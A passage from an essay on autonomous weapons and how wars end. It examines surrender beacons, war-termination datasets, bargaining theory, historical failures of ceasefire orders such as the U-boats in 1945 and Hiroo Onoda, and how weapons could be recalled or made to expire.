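Beacons could weaken the protection that raised hands give now. Once most soldiers had beacons, an attacker could argue that a man who hadn't switched his on had not expressed an intention to surrender as clearly as Article 41 requires. In the Caribbean boat strike, someone reportedly objected that a survivor's waving was not a "two-arm surrender", already treating one customary signal as a requirement.

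Sparrow points out that if the old signals still count, weapons must be able to read them, so the beacon doesn't remove the need for better perception. If only the beacon counts, the policy is disastrous for soldiers whose beacons are lost or broken. He thinks it debatable whether such a policy could be acceptable. It might amount to denying quarter, but no policy can guarantee that every surrender succeeds, so designers might have done enough if their weapons recognised a beacon that every unit had to carry. That defence is weak under Article 41, which doesn't require any equipment for surrender, and it fails completely for fighters who never received a beacon.

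A beacon can add to the old signals without replacing them. An annex to the 1977 protocol already lets medical units use blue lights, radio signals and radar transponders as well as a red cross. Under the annex, the signals do not themselves create the right to protection. A treaty on surrender beacons could include the same rule.

The rule would leave a problem in the software. In the invented example of 1,000 enemy soldiers, when nobody faked surrender, the software picked out 68 people, of whom 19 were surrendering and 49 were still fighting. Suppose that 15 of the 19 now switch on beacons and nobody else does. The weapon spares those 15. Only 4 of the other 53 people are surrendering, so holding fire is the better choice only if a miss is more than 49/4, or about 12, times as bad as a false alarm. Before the beacons, the threshold was 2.6. A weapon programmed to treat a miss as ten times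 as bad would have spared all 19 before. Now it attacks the 4 without beacons, because the missing beacon makes their raised hands less convincing.

To prevent this, the weapon would have to judge raised hands as if beacons did not exist. That rule is easy to write into a treaty but hard to check in software that learns from examples, because the software could learn the link between beacons and real surrenders by itself. A weapon that can't recognise raised hands would still kill people who surrender without beacons, whatever the treaty said. Beacons therefore make most sense for ships, aircraft and vehicles. A weapon used against infantry would still need to recognise raised hands, or have a person watching who could.

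## How wars end

The end of a war is often much harder to date than a surrender, which happens at a particular moment. The German armed forces capitulated in May 1945, and most people date the end of the war in Europe to that month. Legally, the war lasted much longer. The United States did not end its state of war with Germany until October 1951, the Soviet Union waited until 1955, and the treaty that settled Germany's borders dates from 1990. Engineers building a weapon to fight "until the war ends" could have picked any of those years. Germany is one of the clearer cases, because nearly all the fighting stopped within days of the capitulation.

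### Four kinds of ending

In a total defeat, one side loses the ability to fight and accepts whatever terms the winner sets. By May 1945 the Allies had overrun most of Germany, and its high command signed an unconditional surrender. On 23 May the Allies arrested what was left of the German government and then ran the country themselves.

An armistice leaves the underlying dispute unsettled. The Korean War has been halted by an armistice since July 1953, when commanders signed for the UN forces, North Korea and the Chinese volunteers. South Korea never signed, and no peace treaty followed.

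A negotiated settlement deals with the dispute itself. El Salvador's government and the FMLN, an alliance of rebel groups, signed one on 16 January 1992 after twelve years of civil war. The ceasefire began on 1 February, the rebels disarmed in stages and became a political party, and the war formally ended on 15 December.

Other wars fade out. In Algeria, the Armed Islamic Group fought the government through the 1990s. *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz, 2021) dates the end of that conflict to 2003, although the group carried out occasional attacks in 2004 and 2005. By 2010 its remaining members had joined another group, which was still fighting.

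### When researchers count a war as over

Researchers who study war usually use the definitions of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project. Its codebook defines an armed conflict as a dispute over territory or government in which fighting between two sides, at least one of them a government, kills 25 or more people in a calendar year. The conflict counts as ended if fewer than 25 people die in battle the following year.

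To decide how the conflict ended, researchers then check those two years for a peace agreement, a ceasefire or a victory, or for one side ceasing to exist, as the state of Hyderabad did when India absorbed it in 1948. If they find none of these, they record "low activity". That label covers situations as different as the army winning, the rebels turning to peaceful methods and the rebels fighting each other.

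The recorded end date of a war is sometimes a guess. It can be later than the signing of an agreement if the killing continues for a few weeks afterward. Kreutz grades every date on a seven-point scale of certainty. At the top, researchers know the exact day. Near the bottom, their sources disagree so widely that they have to choose the year themselves. If they have no information at all, they enter 31 December of the last year on record.

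Other researchers sometimes classify the same ending differently. *How and When Armed Conflicts End* (Kreutz, 2010) compared 54 endings of conflicts between states in the Uppsala data and another widely used dataset, and the two matched fully on 40. Of the 18 endings that Uppsala called ceasefires, the other dataset listed three as settlements imposed by one side and three as no settlement.

Experts disagree on how many wars are going on. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its data begin in 1946. SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm, counts six.

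### How common each ending is

*How wars end* (Sweijs and Bertolini, 2022) uses Uppsala data on 63 conflicts between states. In 2015, the German development institute IDOS published Kreutz's updated count of 357 civil war endings.

| How the fighting ended | Conflicts between states, 1946–2005 | Civil wars, 1946–2012 | Civil wars still at peace ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victory for one side | 21% | 35% | 61% |
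| Peace agreement | 16% | 12% | 48% |
| Ceasefire | 30% | 13% | 47% |
| No clear outcome | 33% | 41% | 31% |

In both groups, the most common ending is no clear outcome. UCDP has kept extending the data. CSIS's *Peace, Ceasefire, or Stalemate?* uses them in a later tally, where 40 per cent of all wars end without a formal agreement and 30 per cent of wars between states end in victory. CSIS does not say which years the tally covers, so the higher share of victories could come from newer wars or a different way of counting.

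Winning outright has become harder. Sweijs and Bertolini reproduce figures showing that the strong side won 88 per cent of wars against a weak one in the first half of the nineteenth century, but only 45 per cent in the second half of the twentieth. In civil wars, negotiated settlements have become much more common since about 1990.

Only 43 per cent of civil war endings led to ten years of peace. Peace is most likely to last after a victory, but victories tend to come early, after about six months of fighting on average, whereas wars that end in a peace agreement have lasted almost five years. Many victories are over failed coups, which leave less to fight about and fewer people who know how to fight. IDOS therefore considers the case for letting one side win much weaker than it looks from the raw figures. But in Kreutz's 2010 analysis, wars that the government had won were less likely to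 restart even after allowing for how long and how deadly they had been. The effect was smaller for rebel victories and could have been due to chance.

The share of wars that restart depends largely on what counts as the same war. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, has a database that records whether each renewed conflict is over the same issues and whether the same, overlapping or new groups are fighting it. Gates, Nygård and Trappeniers (2016), in *Conflict Recurrence*, found that 159 of 259 armed conflicts had recurred. Jarland, Nygård and colleagues (2020), in *How Should We Understand Patterns of Recurring Conflict?*, found that about half of all episodes of conflict recurred, but that the same two opponents fought each other again in nearly 35 per cent. In an often-quoted estimate from 2002, Paul Collier's team put countries' risk of renewed war within five years at 50 per cent.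 GSDRC, a research service for aid agencies, notes that in about half of the 49 countries in the same data, civil war did not recur in forty years.

Signed peace agreements do not always last either. According to Sweijs and Bertolini, 37 per cent of those reached between 1975 and 2018 broke down, and three-quarters of those failures happened within two years.

### War as bargaining

War destroys lives and property, so there should always be some deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gives two reasons why even rational leaders may fail to reach one. Each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to promise credibly that they will keep the deal. Fearon was explaining why wars break out, but the same obstacles can keep them going.

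Suppose two countries, North and South, are fighting over a province worth 100 to each of them. If they fight to the finish, the winner takes the whole province and each side loses 10 from the extra fighting. North has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Fighting on is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to North and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to South. Any split that gives North between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting on.

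Now suppose neither side knows the odds. North believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and South believes its chance is 60 per cent. North won't accept less than 70 and South won't accept less than 50. Together they want at least 120, but there is only 100 to divide. Talking won't close the gap, because a country that is bluffing about its reserves makes the same claims as one that isn't.

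Battles provide evidence that is harder to fake. After another year, North's offensive has stalled and South is short of shells. North now puts its chance at 65 per cent and South puts its own at 45. Their minimum demands have fallen to 55 and 35, which add up to 90, so they can make a deal. If *V* is the value of the province, *p* each side's estimate of its own chance and *c* its cost of fighting on, a deal is possible when

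V × (p_North + p_South − 1) ≤ c_North + c_South

At first the left side was 40 and the right side 20. After the extra year, the left side was 10. The formula includes only the losses from further fighting, so it leaves out the deaths of earlier years, although these matter a great deal to real governments.

In an older account, the political scientist William Zartman called a war "ripe" for negotiation when both sides are stuck in a painful stalemate and can see a way out. This fits the formula, because a stalemate brings the two estimates closer together and pain raises the costs. In May 2022 Sweijs and Bertolini judged that the war in Ukraine was not ripe, because both sides still expected to gain on the battlefield. The war was still going on more than four years later.

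Learning from battle can't fully explain how wars end, since enemies who have fought for years should know each other's strength fairly well. In *How Wars End*, a study of more than twenty decisions about ending wars, Reiter (2010) asks why Japan refused to negotiate for years after 1942, when many of its leaders already knew the war was lost. In Korea, the front settled into stalemate in 1951, but the war continued for two more years.

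### Deals that nobody can trust

Reiter's answer relies on Fearon's other obstacle, the fear that the enemy will break the deal. In the earlier case, both sides know that North has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and North offers to take 60 and leave South 40. South would normally accept, because fighting on is worth only 30 to it. But suppose North can rearm faster in peacetime and would have a 90 per cent chance of winning in a few years. Fighting would then be worth 80 to North, so it could reopen the dispute and leave South with 20 at most.

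If the years before that happens count for a quarter of the peace's value to South, the deal is worth 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25. Fighting on is worth 30 if it settles the matter for good. Even if North offered 50 today, the most it could rationally concede, the deal would be worth only 27.5 to South, so South fights on even though it knows it will probably lose.

A side in this position may decide that only total victory is safe. Reiter explains on Rorotoko, a website where authors present their books, that a country can annex or occupy a defeated enemy, or replace its government, so that the enemy can't break a peace agreement. This reasoning is behind demands for unconditional surrender.

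Reiter cites Abraham Lincoln as a leader who took this view. In the summer of 1864, support for the American Civil War was collapsing in the North, and Lincoln seemed certain to lose the November election unless he made peace. Peace would have meant giving up the Emancipation Proclamation, which had freed the Confederacy's slaves and encouraged Black Americans to fight for the Union. A deal would have weakened the Union against an enemy that might break the agreement. Lincoln refused to negotiate, and won the election anyway.

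This problem is especially severe in civil wars, because the losing side usually has to live under the winner's government. In *Civil war termination* (2013), James Fearon and David Laitin model power-sharing as a lottery in which each side may end up either with full control or dead, so fighting on can be safer. Their model predicts that civil wars tend to end after a sudden change in one side's strength or tolerance for losses, such as when a foreign backer arrives or leaves. If that is right, the end of a war may depend on a foreign government's decision that nobody on the battlefield can observe.

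### Leaders who gamble and planners who don't look ahead

So far, North and South have each acted like a single person. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans examines what happens to the leaders themselves after a defeat. Democratic leaders who lose a war usually lose only their office. Harsh dictators can often survive a modest defeat by repressing their critics. Leaders in between, who have repressed enough people to make enemies but can't silence them all, may face prison, exile or death after even a modest defeat.

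A leader who would go to prison for accepting poor terms has reason to continue a war that is going badly. If fighting on brings a 10 per cent chance of victory and a 90 per cent chance of ruin, which also means prison, the gamble may be terrible for the country, but the leader has nothing to lose. Goemans's main case is Germany in the First World War, whose leaders raised their demands as their prospects got worse. New leaders find it easier to admit that a war has failed, but CSIS goes too far in claiming that ending any war requires a change in the governing coalition, since plenty of leaders have ended wars they started.

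Fred Iklé, an American strategist, argued in *Every War Must End* (1971) that governments plan the opening of a war in detail and hardly plan its end. Officers can count ships and work out timetables, but nobody can calculate when an enemy will give up. Japan's leaders prepared the attack on Pearl Harbor carefully but had only a vague hope that the United States would tire of the war and negotiate. The same neglect could affect autonomous weapons, because before launch, perhaps in the first week of a war, engineers and officers have to write the rule for when the weapons stop.

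### A weapon told to fight until the war ends

Software can't act on "until the war ends" unless someone translates it into facts that a machine can check. A weapon programmed to wait for a peace treaty in Korea would still be fighting 73 years after the armistice, even though a signed treaty seems like the most precise test. Accepting any signed agreement would fix that case but not Algeria, where the fighting gradually stopped without one. In El Salvador, the same rule would have stopped the weapon 16 days before the ceasefire began, which its owners might not have accepted.

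The weapon could instead fight until the enemy's government or army no longer existed, but in most wars both sides survive. Even in Germany in 1945, this rule would have stopped the weapon too late. The Allies arrested the German government on 23 May, two weeks after the capitulation, and until then the weapon would have kept attacking soldiers who had already laid down their arms.

Silence is easier for a machine to detect. A weapon could listen for gunfire and shut itself down after a quiet period, but it is hard to say how long that period should be. In Myanmar, fighting has died down for a few years and then flared up again. The Uppsala rule allows for some of this by waiting for a full calendar year, but this causes a long delay. If the last battle took place on 1 March 2030, nobody could be sure that the conflict had ended under the rule until the end of 2031, 22 months later. A weapon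 that followed the rule could also keep the war going by itself. If it killed 25 enemy soldiers in 2031, the conflict would still count as active, and the weapon would keep fighting into 2032.

The position of the front line is also a poor guide to whether a war has ended, because a stalemate and an armistice can look much the same from the air. In Korea, the front barely moved during the last two years of the war, and it has barely moved since.

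Any rule that automatically shuts weapons down also affects whether governments are willing to make peace. If North's drones shut down for good when it signs, while South's infantry stay in their trenches, signing weakens North. North has the same reason to distrust the deal as South had in the earlier example. Armies that know how often agreements break down will want weapons they can switch back on, and their enemies will know that the shutdown can be reversed.

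A government could avoid all these tests by deciding when the war is over and sending a stop order. That would suit Korea or El Salvador, where leaders agreed on a time, but in Algeria there was no obvious day to send the order. After a revolution, the new government might be unable to send it. In Romania, rebels ousted Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime on 23 December 1989, by Kreutz's dating, but forces loyal to him fought on until 25 December. An autonomous weapon launched by the old regime would have accepted orders only from someone who held the regime's secret key, which the new government might not have had.

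## How the order to stop travels, and why some soldiers fought on

After a government agrees to stop fighting, its order still has to reach everyone who is fighting for it. Article 38 of the regulations attached to the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907) requires the parties to notify the competent authorities and the troops of an armistice "officially and in good time". Hostilities then stop as soon as the notice arrives or on a date the parties have fixed.

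If each unit stops fighting when it is notified, units stop at different times, and a unit that has heard the news may face one that has not. If the parties instead set an hour for the fighting to stop, they can allow time for slow messages, but soldiers who already know about the armistice may lawfully keep killing until then.

Under the regulations, if private persons violate an armistice on their own initiative, Article 41 lets the injured side demand only punishment and compensation. If the other party itself seriously violates the armistice, Article 40 lets the injured side denounce it and, in urgent cases, resume fighting at once. Attacks by a drone are unlikely to count as the acts of a private person, and the convention makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do. An army that launches a weapon it can't contact might therefore give the enemy a legal reason to restart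 the war.

### New Orleans and the unratified peace

People often say the Battle of New Orleans was fought only because news travelled slowly. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent, in what is now Belgium, on 24 December 1814. On 8 January 1815 Andrew Jackson's troops drove back a British assault on New Orleans. The British lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured, and the Americans about 70.

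The Battle of New Orleans was fought before the peace took effect, although the introduction to the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)* places it "after the official peace". Under Article 1 of the treaty, hostilities would end only when both sides had ratified. The two governments exchanged ratifications on 17 February, 40 days after the battle, according to the notes to the *Treaty of Peace and Amity* in a collection of American treaties. A messenger who reached Jackson on the morning of 8 January could have told him that peace was likely, but not that he had to stop fighting. Faster communication would still have helped, because the United States could have ratified sooner if the text hadn't had to cross the Atlantic by ship.

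The negotiators knew how slowly orders travelled at sea. Under Article 2, each side had to return any ship it captured more than a set number of days after ratification. The limit was 12 days along most of the North American coast, 30 in the English Channel and the Gulf of Mexico, 40 in the Baltic and the Mediterranean, and up to 120 in the most remote waters.

Even these limits were too short for one American captain. On 30 June 1815, six weeks after the 90-day limit for the area, the USS *Peacock* met a small British warship, the *Nautilus*, in the strait between Java and Sumatra. The British commander called across that their countries were at peace. Lewis Warrington, the *Peacock*'s captain, suspected a trick because the news came from the enemy. He told the commander to lower his flag, and when the commander refused, Warrington opened fire and killed several of the British crew.

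### Fighting until the appointed hour

By 1918, armies could send orders almost instantly over long distances. Germany and the Allies signed their armistice shortly after 5 a.m. on 11 November, and it took effect at 11. Bunk, an American history website, reports that the main terms went out at once by radio and telephone to army commands on both sides. The news took longer to reach the forward trenches, which was one reason the armistice did not take effect sooner. Many Allied commanders who knew about the armistice still went ahead with attacks planned for that morning.

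Rodricks (2021), citing the historian Joseph Persico, gives 10,944 casualties on the Western Front between the signing of the armistice and 11 o'clock, including 2,738 deaths. But Bunk points out that the armies counted their losses by the day, so the deaths include men who died before the signing. Commonwealth records show 863 deaths on 11 November, according to the History Learning Site, but some of these men died of earlier wounds.

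American forces suffered more than 3,500 casualties on 11 November 1918, according to RealClearHistory's *Wasted American Lives on Armistice Day* (2016). In a letter described by HistoryNet, a former officer of the 92nd Division complained that the division had received orders to make its final charge at 10:30. At 10:59 an American sergeant, Henry Gunther, charged a German machine-gun post. The gunners knew the armistice would begin in a minute and tried to wave him back, but shot him when he kept coming.

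When a congressman asked whether American lives had been wasted, General John Pershing, the American commander, replied that he had been following orders from the Allied commander, Ferdinand Foch, to keep up the pressure until the armistice took effect. Foch had also refused a German request to stop fighting during the negotiations. Bunk estimates that this refusal led to 6,750 deaths and left nearly 15,000 wounded.

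The Korean armistice had a longer delay. The commanders' delegates signed it at 10 a.m. on 27 July 1953, and it required a ceasefire twelve hours later. A few hours after the signing, an American fighter pilot shot down a Soviet transport plane, killing 21 people by the Soviet account. An American bomber dropped its last bombs at 9:36 p.m., 24 minutes before the deadline.

In both wars most units received the order, believed it and obeyed it, but the order allowed them to go on fighting for hours. Autonomous weapons could stop at an exact time if they had accurate clocks, but this would not protect people they attacked before the deadline. The delay between sending the order and the deadline also has to be longer than the longest time a unit might spend out of contact, or some units will miss the deadline. For an infantry company in 1918 that might have been a few hours, but for a submarine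 it could be weeks.

### The U-boats of May 1945

A submarine deep underwater can't receive ordinary radio signals. By 1945 many German submarines, or U-boats, had a schnorkel, an air pipe that let them run their diesel engines just below the surface. They could hide for weeks without surfacing, but they often missed messages.

At 3:14 p.m. on 4 May, Karl Dönitz, who had become Germany's head of state after Hitler's suicide, ordered all U-boats to stop fighting and return to base. The British official history, quoted in Hoheisel-Huxmann's *Der Fronteinsatz des Ubootes U 2511* (2000), counts 45 U-boats in the Atlantic at the time, of which only eight obeyed at once. Hezlet's *British and Allied Submarine Operations in World War II* counts 57 at sea in all, but also finds that only eight obeyed at once. The rest either had not received the order or disregarded it.

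One of the eight was U-2511, whose captain said that a few hours after receiving the order he had slipped past a British cruiser's escorts, come within 600 metres, and left without firing. Another historian, Axel Niestlé, has argued that the two vessels could not have met. Hoheisel-Huxmann thinks they could have, but can't prove it.

Other U-boats went on attacking. On 5 May, U-853 sank the American coal ship *Black Point* off Rhode Island, killing 12 of its 46 crew, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 047* (2020). American ships sank U-853 early the next morning and U-881 a few hours later. U-881 lost its whole crew and had probably never received Dönitz's order. Late on 7 May, U-2336 sank two merchant ships, the *Sneland I* and the *Avondale Park*, off the east coast of Scotland, killing nine people. According to the website Scottish Shipwrecks, it is unclear whether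 the captain had heard the order.

An order to stop can fail in three ways. It may not arrive, the people who receive it may not believe it, or they may believe it and refuse to obey. Afterwards it can be hard to tell which happened, partly because a captain accused of refusing has good reason to claim that he suspected a trick.

Germany's most powerful long-wave station went off the air in mid-April 1945, and the German submarine U-530 gradually lost reception from another. Between about 4 and 7 May, U-530 fired eight torpedoes at convoys off New York, all of which missed, according to the U.S. Navy's *Report on the Interrogation of Prisoners from U-530* (1945). On 15 or 16 May it picked up an uncoded message in German demanding that U-boats surrender. The officers doubted the message because they didn't recognize its signature, and the captain, Otto Wermuth, headed for Argentina.

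On this account, the order first failed to arrive and then the officers didn't believe it. But Wermuth had told interrogators in Argentina that the message arrived on 8 May, according to the U-boat Archive's *Resume of Interrogation of Lieut.(j.g.) Otto Wermuth*. He then changed the date to 10 May and called the message an enemy trick. His interrogators had little doubt that he knew it was authentic, which would mean he refused to obey it.

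The evidence of refusal is stronger for U-977, which reached Argentina on 17 August after 107 days at sea. Its captain, Heinz Schaeffer, said he had considered the surrender signals illegitimate because they were uncoded and signed "Allied Committee". He also cited a slogan posted on German ships that Germany would never capitulate. But he had other motives, including a fear of captivity and the hope of a better life in Argentina. The U.S. Navy's *Report on the Interrogation of Prisoners from U-977* (1945) also describes long discussions aboard after the surrender became official on 8 May. Two days later, Schaeffer let 16 of the 48 men go ashore in rubber boats near Bergen, Norway, to make their way home, which suggests he believed the war was over.

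U-234 was carrying cargo to Japan and had lost radio contact, partly because the navy had switched to a new series of transmissions that the crew didn't know about. When it picked up the surrender order on 10 May, its officers had doubts, and they and the passengers argued for two or three days about what to do. Then they heard other U-boats obeying. According to the U.S. Navy's *Report on Interrogation of the Crew of U-234* (1945), those messages led the captain to report his position. An enemy could have faked the order fairly easily, so the replies were better evidence because a whole fleet's messages would have been much harder to fake.

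Even when soldiers know who sent an order, they may doubt that he sent it freely. On 5 May, Dönitz's staff apparently transmitted a code word telling crews to sink their own U-boats. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Victory in Europe* reports that Dönitz seems to have withdrawn the order within eight minutes, yet crews sank another 87 U-boats that day. Some officers reportedly believed that he had withdrawn it only under British pressure.

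In the book review *The Surrender of the U-Boat Fleet 1945*, Boyd (2025) notes that most of the 156 U-boats that surrendered did so on or shortly after 7 May, and that only a handful disobeyed the order.

### Princes as messengers

Japan had a harder task, because it had about three million soldiers overseas, many of them cut off, and had taught them never to surrender. Emperor Hirohito announced the end of the war by radio on 15 August 1945. The public had never heard his voice, so few soldiers could have recognised it. He spoke in formal court language and never used the word "surrender".

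The next day he ordered all his forces to stop fighting. The Japanese government told the Allies it expected the order to take two days to reach forces in Japan, six in China and most of South-East Asia, eight on the island of Bougainville, and twelve to reach the headquarters in New Guinea and the Philippines. It could not predict when, or whether, front-line troops there would hear.

Hirohito also sent three princes to deliver the order in person. Prince Takeda went to Manchuria, Prince Asaka to China, and Prince Kan'in to the southern armies, whose commander in Singapore had at first intended to fight on. Senior officers knew the princes by sight, so an enemy would have found their visits harder to fake than a leaflet or a broadcast. But the princes went to the main headquarters, and the officers there still had to pass the order down to men hiding in the hills.

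### Hiroo Onoda on Lubang

Hiroo Onoda, a 22-year-old lieutenant trained in guerrilla warfare, landed on the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944. He tells the story in his 1974 memoir, *No Surrender*. He had orders to wreck the island's airfield and pier and to lead its garrison in guerrilla fighting. His divisional commander forbade him to kill himself and told him that the army would come back for him, whether it took three years or five. Until then he was to keep fighting as long as he had one soldier left to lead.

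American troops landed in February 1945 and quickly defeated the garrison. Onoda retreated into the mountains, and eventually three other men were left with him: Yuichi Akatsu, Shoichi Shimada and Kinshichi Kozuka.

In October 1945 four Japanese soldiers found a leaflet from the islanders saying that the war had ended on 15 August. Somebody had shot at them a few days before, so they thought the leaflet was a trick. Later that year aircraft dropped copies of a surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese commander in the Philippines. The soldiers found the wording odd and decided that the Americans had forged the order.

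Akatsu slipped away in 1949 and surrendered the following year. He helped searchers appeal to the others, but they regarded him as a traitor. In 1952 aircraft dropped letters and photographs from the men's families, which they also found reasons not to believe. In 1959 Onoda's brother came to Lubang and called to him through a loudspeaker. Onoda heard him sing, but when the voice went off key he concluded that the singer was an impostor.

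Searchers also left Japanese newspapers, but Onoda decided that the Americans had doctored real papers. He had left home when people were vowing that all hundred million Japanese would die before the country surrendered. The newspapers showed people in Japan going about their lives, so he concluded that the country had not surrendered.

Meanwhile Onoda and his men raided farms for food and burned harvested rice, partly to signal that they were still active. They also shot islanders they regarded as enemies. The usual estimate is that they killed about 30 people and wounded about 100. A search party shot Shimada dead in 1954, and the police killed Kozuka in 1972 while he and Onoda were burning rice.

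In February 1974 a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found and befriended Onoda, who still would not leave without an order from a superior. Suzuki went home, and the Japanese government traced Yoshimi Taniguchi, the major who had given Onoda his orders in 1944 and was now a bookseller. On 9 March Taniguchi met Onoda on Lubang and read him an order to cease all military activity. Onoda recalls waiting for Taniguchi to come closer and whisper the real orders. When Taniguchi didn't, Onoda unloaded his rifle. Ferdinand Marcos, the Philippine president, pardoned Onoda.

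The memoir is Onoda's own defence, and parts of it are hard to believe. From the mid-1960s he had a radio and listened to foreign broadcasts. Shin Ikeda, who ghostwrote the memoir, later published his own book, which challenged the heroic picture of Onoda and questioned whether he had been unaware that the war was over. Even if Onoda knew, he had a reason to refuse to surrender, since he could expect punishment or revenge for the killings. But he came out within weeks of being promised an order from Taniguchi, which fits his claim that he was waiting for one.

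Shoichi Yokoi, a sergeant who hid on Guam until two local men caught him in January 1972, admitted that he had known since about 1952 that the war was over. He had stayed in hiding because the army had taught him that capture was a disgrace worse than death. Teruo Nakamura, an indigenous Taiwanese private, was the last of the three to be found. Indonesian soldiers captured him in December 1974 on the island of Morotai, where he was living alone. They had reportedly approached his hut waving a Japanese flag and singing the Japanese anthem. Japan had given up Taiwan, his home, in 1945.

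### Why more leaflets did not help

Onoda's disbelief looks absurd, but some of it follows from ordinary reasoning about evidence. Suppose a soldier thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the war is over. The odds are then 1 to 9. Each new message changes the odds according to how much likelier it would be if the war were over than if it were still going on:

new odds = old odds × P(message, if the war is over) / P(message, if it is not)

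An enemy can easily print leaflets during a war, so a soldier might be only twice as likely to find one announcing peace if the war is over as if it is still going on. If he had put the chance that the war was over at 10 per cent, the leaflet would raise it to about 18 per cent. A second copy would add almost nothing, because anyone who printed one, honestly or not, would probably have printed thousands. Messages from independent sources would raise his estimate much faster.

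| What the soldier receives | Odds that the war is over | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One leaflet | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Ten copies of that leaflet | Barely above 2 to 9 | About 18% |
| Ten independent messages, each twice as likely if the war is over | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |
| One order that is 1,000 times as likely if the war is over | 1,000 to 9 | 99% |

Taniguchi's visit was like the case in the last row of the table. Anyone could have sent a leaflet, but to fake the visit the Americans would have had to find the right officer and persuade him to betray his own man, which was very unlikely while the war was still on.

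Onoda had more than leaflets, though. His brother's voice, the family photographs and the newspapers reached him in different forms over many years, and should have done much more to convince him that the war was over than ten copies of one leaflet. But he attributed them all to a single American intelligence operation, so he treated them as one source. He could explain away anything this way except an order from someone he thought the Americans could not control.

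Gunfire also misled him. If a soldier is half as likely to be shot at when the war is over, being shot at lowers the odds that it is over from 2 to 9 back to 1 to 9, cancelling the effect of the leaflet. On Lubang the police shot at the Japanese because they were killing people and burning crops, so the holdouts' own raids kept producing evidence that the war was still going on. A weapon waiting for a quiet period could likewise provoke the fire that keeps it fighting.

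The soldier's starting belief matters too. If he first thinks there is only a 0.1 per cent chance that the war is over, the order in the last row will raise that to just 50 per cent. Whether he then lays down his rifle depends on how bad he thinks it is to surrender during a war, compared with fighting on after it. If he thinks surrendering is 20 times as bad, he needs to be more than 95 per cent sure that the war is over. Armies that tell soldiers their country will never surrender lower the soldiers' starting belief that the war is over and raise the level of certainty they need before they stop fighting.

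### A weapon in the holdout's place

The comparison with machines works best for orders that don't arrive. A drone can miss the end of the war without malfunctioning. If it switches off its receiver to avoid detection, it has the same problem as a submerged U-boat, and if it carries an outdated list of radio frequencies, it has the same problem as U-234.

The comparison with soldiers also partly holds for those who didn't believe the war was over. A weapon can't doubt that its country would surrender, but its designers may give it the same rule Onoda followed, to stop only on orders from a source already established as trusted. They would be guarding against a trick, as Warrington was in 1815, and a digitally signed order is much harder to forge than a leaflet.

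A weapon that accepts only a signed order to stop would in some ways be harder to stop than Onoda, because it would ignore all other evidence that the war was over, however strong. Onoda at least read the newspapers and talked to Suzuki, and U-234's captain considered what other crews were doing. Designers could program the weapon to weigh news broadcasts or the behaviour of other weapons, but an enemy could then try to fake that evidence.

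Some men refused to surrender for reasons that a drone does not have. Yokoi stayed in hiding from shame, and Schaeffer sailed to Argentina partly to avoid a prison camp. A drone that receives a valid order and works properly will stop, unless someone has built it to ignore such orders or to keep attacking after it loses contact with its commanders. People can still keep it fighting, for example if a commander receives the order but never transmits it.

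Human soldiers also differed in when they stopped fighting, which limited the damage. Most Japanese soldiers accepted the surrender in 1945, including most of the survivors on Lubang, and Akatsu gave up 24 years before Onoda. Drones that shared an outdated key would all reject the order. In 1974 Japan could still find Taniguchi and send him to Lubang to order Onoda to stop, although the army he had served in no longer existed. If a defeated government had destroyed the only copy of its drones' key, nobody could give them an order they would accept.

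## Recalling weapons and making them expire

Onoda stopped fighting when an officer he trusted came to Lubang and read him an order. An autonomous weapon that is still searching for targets after a war needs to be recalled or to expire. Recall means stopping the weapon after launch by sending it a message. This can work at any moment, but only if the message gets through and the weapon accepts it. Expiry means that the weapon destroys or deactivates itself after a set time. It needs no message, but someone has to choose the time limit before launch, without knowing when the war will end.

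### Bombers that turned back

In the late 1950s the US Air Force worried that a Soviet surprise attack would destroy its nuclear bombers on the ground. It could save them by sending them up at the first warning, but the warning might be false. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, written in 1958, explains how it planned to do this without starting a war by mistake:

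1. Before take-off, each crew learns of a turning point on the route to its target.
2. When an alarm comes, the bombers take off and fly towards that point, although nobody has yet decided to attack.
3. A crew that receives the "go" word carries on to the target.
4. A crew that reaches the point without receiving it turns round and flies home.

Under the Air Force's "Fail Safe" rule, bombers turned back unless they received an order to attack, so a crew with a broken radio would go home. If the rule had been to attack unless recalled, any broken radio could have led to a nuclear strike.

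The rule would also have weakened a real attack. In tests, 95 per cent of the aircraft received the "go" word, so about five bombers in every hundred would have gone home by mistake. The Air Force accepted this and expected to get close to 100 per cent. It also claimed that the bombers could take off without "the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false, which overlooked the possibility of a false "go" order. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reports that crews who received an order to proceed had to check it with their base and put it through several cross-checks.

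President Dwight Eisenhower approved the system in 1958 under the name "Positive Control". *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) describes a slightly different version, in which the bombers circled near Soviet territory until they received orders to attack or return. Later in 1958, B-52 bombers from a base in Maine took turns staying in the air around the clock for three months. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, headquarters sent the crews frequent radio messages that needed no answer, and a different version of the message would have committed them to combat. Crews knew from the routine messages that their radios still worked.

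### Missiles that nobody can call back

The 1958 memorandum warned that missiles "could not be turned back" if an alarm proved false. For the same reason, a planning board of the National Security Council doubted in 1960 that American policy would allow anyone to launch "irrecallable" missiles on the evidence of a warning system alone. Burr describes such a false alarm during Jimmy Carter's presidency. The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call one night reporting that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Somebody had put a tape for a military exercise into a warning computer. Brzezinski learned of the mistake just before he was due to call Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide how to respond.

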